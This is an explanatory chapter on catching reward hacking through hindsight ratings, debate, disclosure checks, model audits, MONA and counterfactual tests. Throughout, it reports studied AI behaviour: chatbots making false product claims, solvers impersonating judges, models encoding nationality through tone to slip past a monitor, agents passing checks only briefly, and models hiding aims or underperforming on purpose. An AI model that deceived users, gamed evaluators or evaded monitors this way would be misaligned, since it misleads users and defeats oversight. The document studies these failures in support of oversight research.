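A watchdog group can search for loopholes in a tax bill by comparing what the bill allows with what the legislators want, without waiting for a strategy to fail somewhere. Detecting any exploit that keeps its score in every setting likewise requires information that the score leaves out. This information can come from later events, better-informed evaluators, the people affected, or the AI system itself.

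### Waiting for the outcome

A shopper can judge a sales assistant's advice about a television much better once the television has arrived. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to how chatbots learn from ratings. Normally, evaluators rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen next, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the user first makes a decision, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that result.

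The main experiments took place in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper had a requirement, such as an 8K screen. Liang and colleagues scored the true value of each conversation as 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable TV cost $1,200 would score 0.8.

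A large language model played the shopper and simulated the results, and two smaller models were trained as chatbots. When the shopper rated conversations immediately, one chatbot finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true value of −0.71. In one conversation, it claimed that two products had 8K screens when none did. When the shopper learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the conversation, the same chatbot finished with a rating of 0.41 and a true value of 0.18.

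Simulation avoids a long wait and keeps bad advice from harming real people. The simulated results can be wrong, but the errors don't depend on what the chatbot promised, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own small model, the true value was still 0.12.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant rated the conversation twice, and buyers learned between the two ratings whether the product met their requirement.

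| Ratings used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The second ratings separate them. The comparison resembles a transfer test, but it changes what the shopper knows instead of the setting. It works because misleading advice, unlike honest advice, depends on the shopper's ignorance.

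Later outcomes are less useful when they take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues assume that each step into the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. If evaluators see only the first $N$ steps after the user's decision, they miss up to a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the possible value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this share is 31% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still 60% after 50 steps. Most of a purchase's value appears soon, but the value of career advice may take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture causes and effects that unfold over many stages.

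People also see only the results of the choice they made. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before the second rating. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that learned to talk users out of their trips. A second rating would not have exposed this behavior, because those users would never have found out how their trips would have gone.

Finally, a system may be able to disguise the outcome. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, but a system that keeps acting can influence what people see later. The agents that restored a computer service just long enough to pass the checks had it working by the time anyone looked. To catch them, a tester would have to measure the outcome at a time or in a way that the agents could not anticipate or influence.

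### Giving evaluators more help

When the outcome comes too late, evaluators can get more time or help to judge the strategy itself. This works only if someone with more time or knowledge could see the flaw. That was true of the long passages Wen and colleagues used, since readers without a time limit had found the right answers.

People who get help from an AI adviser may simply trust it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model and were less accurate overall than the model alone. Some participants typically deferred to the model, which was right about 75% of the time. If the adviser is also the system being tested, people who defer to it are not checking it.

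In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed another method, called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors. The method assumes that true claims are easier to defend against attack than false ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Their five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements. In the main debate experiment, people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another experiment, people could question a single AI adviser that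 argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance variation.

The gain from debate looks large partly because that group started so low. If its members had guessed at random the second time, their expected accuracy would have been 50%. With only about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3%. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A developer could use these high-confidence verdicts and send the rest for further checks.

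Debate also seems to make people less likely to abandon a correct answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Those with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, but in 8.6% of debates.

However, skilled rhetoric can still sway the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks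 that had swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen ones might have a smaller effect.

Speaking order made an even bigger difference. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this difference may come from the stories.

### Debate during training

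A trained debater will look for such tricks, so debate depends on whether its opponent can expose them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without a critic. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, so they could see when reward and accuracy diverged.

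Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the same model also played a critic who argued that each solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because developers can't tell when to stop training if they have no correct answers to check against.

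The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution.

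In a separate experiment, the critic's reward depended on the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore spot an exploit but fail to convince the person or model that decides the score.

The critic also has to notice the flaw. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without further training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Leading models make correlated errors, so some flaws will probably escape both the critic and the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other kinds of contest between an AI system and its overseer. According to the 2026 paper,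 debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

### Telling people how the strategy works

People can often resist a trick once they know how it works, but a good argument should still convince someone who understands why it is persuasive. A tester can therefore explain the strategy to one group, leave a second group uninformed, and compare the results. This disclosure check requires that the tester know how the strategy works, and that people understand the explanation and be free to act on it.

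Suppose a shop sells a fridge for £600, and 12 out of 100 shoppers buy it when they hear no sales argument. An honest salesperson points out that the fridge uses £40 less electricity a year than a similar £500 fridge, so the extra £100 pays for itself in two and a half years. A misleading sign reads "Was £900, now £600". The sign is literally true, because one branch charged £900 for a week in January, but nobody bought the fridge at that price.

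The tester tells half the shoppers where each claim comes from and why the shop uses it. The figures below are invented.

| Sales argument | Buyers per 100, uninformed | Buyers per 100, informed | Share of the argument's effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Lower electricity bills | 40 | 38 | 26 of 28 extra buyers (93%) |
| "Was £900, now £600" | 50 | 15 | 3 of 38 extra buyers (8%) |

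A transfer test in another town with similar shoppers would again result in 40 and 50 buyers, so the sign would still come out ahead. Both arguments would pass a check of whether each claim is literally true. Telling shoppers about the week in January would separate the two arguments, because the sign depends on shoppers not knowing about it.

Some acceptable strategies also depend on ignorance. Telling a guest about a surprise party ruins the surprise, though the guest would probably have been delighted by it. A poker bluff fails if the opponent sees the cards, but poker players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing. A tester who treated every drop in success after disclosure as evidence of an exploit would wrongly condemn both.

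One remedy is to disclose the general policy instead of the particular case. Poker players know that their opponents bluff, and bluffing still works. Suppose the pot holds £100 and a player bets £100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls risks £100 to win £200. If a third of these bets are bluffs, the opponent wins £200 one time in three and loses £100 two times in three, so calling gains nothing on average. Even an opponent who knows this rule exactly can't do better by calling more or less often.

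The tester can also ask people whether they accept the policy. Most guests would accept friends who sometimes plan surprises, but few shoppers would accept a shop that advertises discounts from prices nobody paid. People's answers may be unreliable, but they address whether a strategy is acceptable, which the tester cannot judge from its success rate alone.

An unacceptable strategy can also survive disclosure, because passing the check shows only that a strategy doesn't depend on ignorance. A blackmail victim knows how the threat works and may pay anyway. Drivers who learn that pricing software keeps fuel expensive still need to buy it.

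The detective-story experiment offers some indirect evidence on how much knowing about a trick helps people resist it. Only 88 people (30%) correctly identified which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about tricks only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected one side may have been quicker to call it biased. A proper disclosure check would explain the trick to randomly chosen people before they decide. The explanation would need to be specific, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI labels and generic warnings are not enough.

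### Auditing the model

A tester who doesn't know how a strategy works can look for clues in the AI system itself, either in the reasoning that language models often write out before they answer or in measurements of the activity inside the network. Both approaches work only if whatever leads the model to use the exploit leaves a trace that an auditor can recognise. Written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what drives a model's behaviour, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls for auditing techniques that go beyond it.

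In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim in a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one team trained the model to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Other teams, who were not told the aim, then examined the model's behaviour, internal activity and training data. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (2026). They relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team could not access.

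The aim these teams found was to exploit evaluators' blind spots, which a transfer test would miss. But the audits relied on training data, which outsiders rarely have, and this limits who can do them. It may also limit what audits can find, because if a chatbot learns a trick from millions of ratings, each rating may look harmless and no document in the data has to mention the trick.

*AuditBench* extends the method to 56 models with various hidden behaviours. Its designers trained the models not to confess, because a model that admits its aim when asked is too easy to catch, and researchers learn little from it about real concealment. Auditors' success rate varied with the method used to train the behaviour into the model. *AuditBench* also cites an experiment in which auditors who could only exchange messages with models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

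In both projects, the researchers planted the behaviour, so they could check whether auditors found it. An exploit that arises during ordinary training may look different inside the network, which could be why the probe Wen and colleagues tried failed on the model they trained. There may also be no hidden aim to find if, for example, a chatbot writes too many lists simply out of habit, because its reward model scored them highly.

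### Removing the reward for unforeseen plans

Developers can also try to stop training from producing certain exploits in the first place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for exploits that need several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so it can teach an agent to use its early actions to set up an exploit, even if no person understands the plan. At step $i$, the agent learns to maximise

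$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement. The agent learns to maximise

$$r_i + a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

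Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task, and then for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. For example, if thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones, the totals with $\gamma = 1$ are 1.6 and 2, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests when the model writes them, which is 1 either way, so it gives no reason to make them trivial. In the experiment, MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by a separate set of high-quality tests.

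The second environment involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with doubt, and then based its decision on that tone. The monitor didn't catch this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

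The third was a simple grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box so they could score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

These tests were deliberately simple. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as one flattering reply, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer who approves its actions. MONA would remove the incentive to spend ten conversations gaining someone's trust for a later trick, unless each conversation looked useful in itself to the overseer.

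MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's unconventional move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In early 2025 they advised developers not to use it on the AI systems of the time, because they believed people could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

MONA conflicts with hindsight feedback in one respect. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer's approval depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from the rewritten application. The model went back to signalling nationality because this improved the copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a weakness of hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method. Feedback based on outcomes can expose a false promise, but it can also reward a plan that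 succeeds for a reason nobody has noticed. Developers could reduce this conflict by using outcomes only to check a finished system, not to train it.

### Transfer tests with a known suspect

The loan experiment also shows that a transfer test can detect an exploit once someone suspects what it depends on. To find out whether decisions depended on nationality, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. Testing the model on new applicants from the same population would not have revealed this dependence, because nationality would have predicted the right decision for them too.

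A later outcome, a critic's objection or an audit can raise such a suspicion, and a transfer test can then check it. If an audit suggests that a chatbot treats vulnerable users differently, a tester can change only the signs of vulnerability in a set of messages and compare the replies, because the average approval might barely change even if the replies differ.

Transfer tests also take little enough effort that evaluators can run them before anything that needs expert time. In the earlier pool of 100 strategies, a transfer test left about 74 to examine, and almost none of those were artifact exploits. The evaluators could then spend their time on flaws that no change of setting would expose. But a strategy that passes needs as much scrutiny as any other because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, reward hacking can occur even when a system generalises perfectly.

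These checks also need to be tested on new examples, because a probe, critic or panel of judges may work well on the examples its designers used and fail on others. Carro and colleagues tested for this by asking some people a different question on the same topic after the debate. Their accuracy was 58.4%, close to the result for the debated question but not statistically distinguishable from guessing. A drop in a detector's accuracy is easier to interpret than a drop in a strategy's score, because the tester knows the right answers. Before relying on a new auditing tool, a developer can plant several kinds of hidden aim in test models, tune the tool on some of them, and measure how many of the others it finds.
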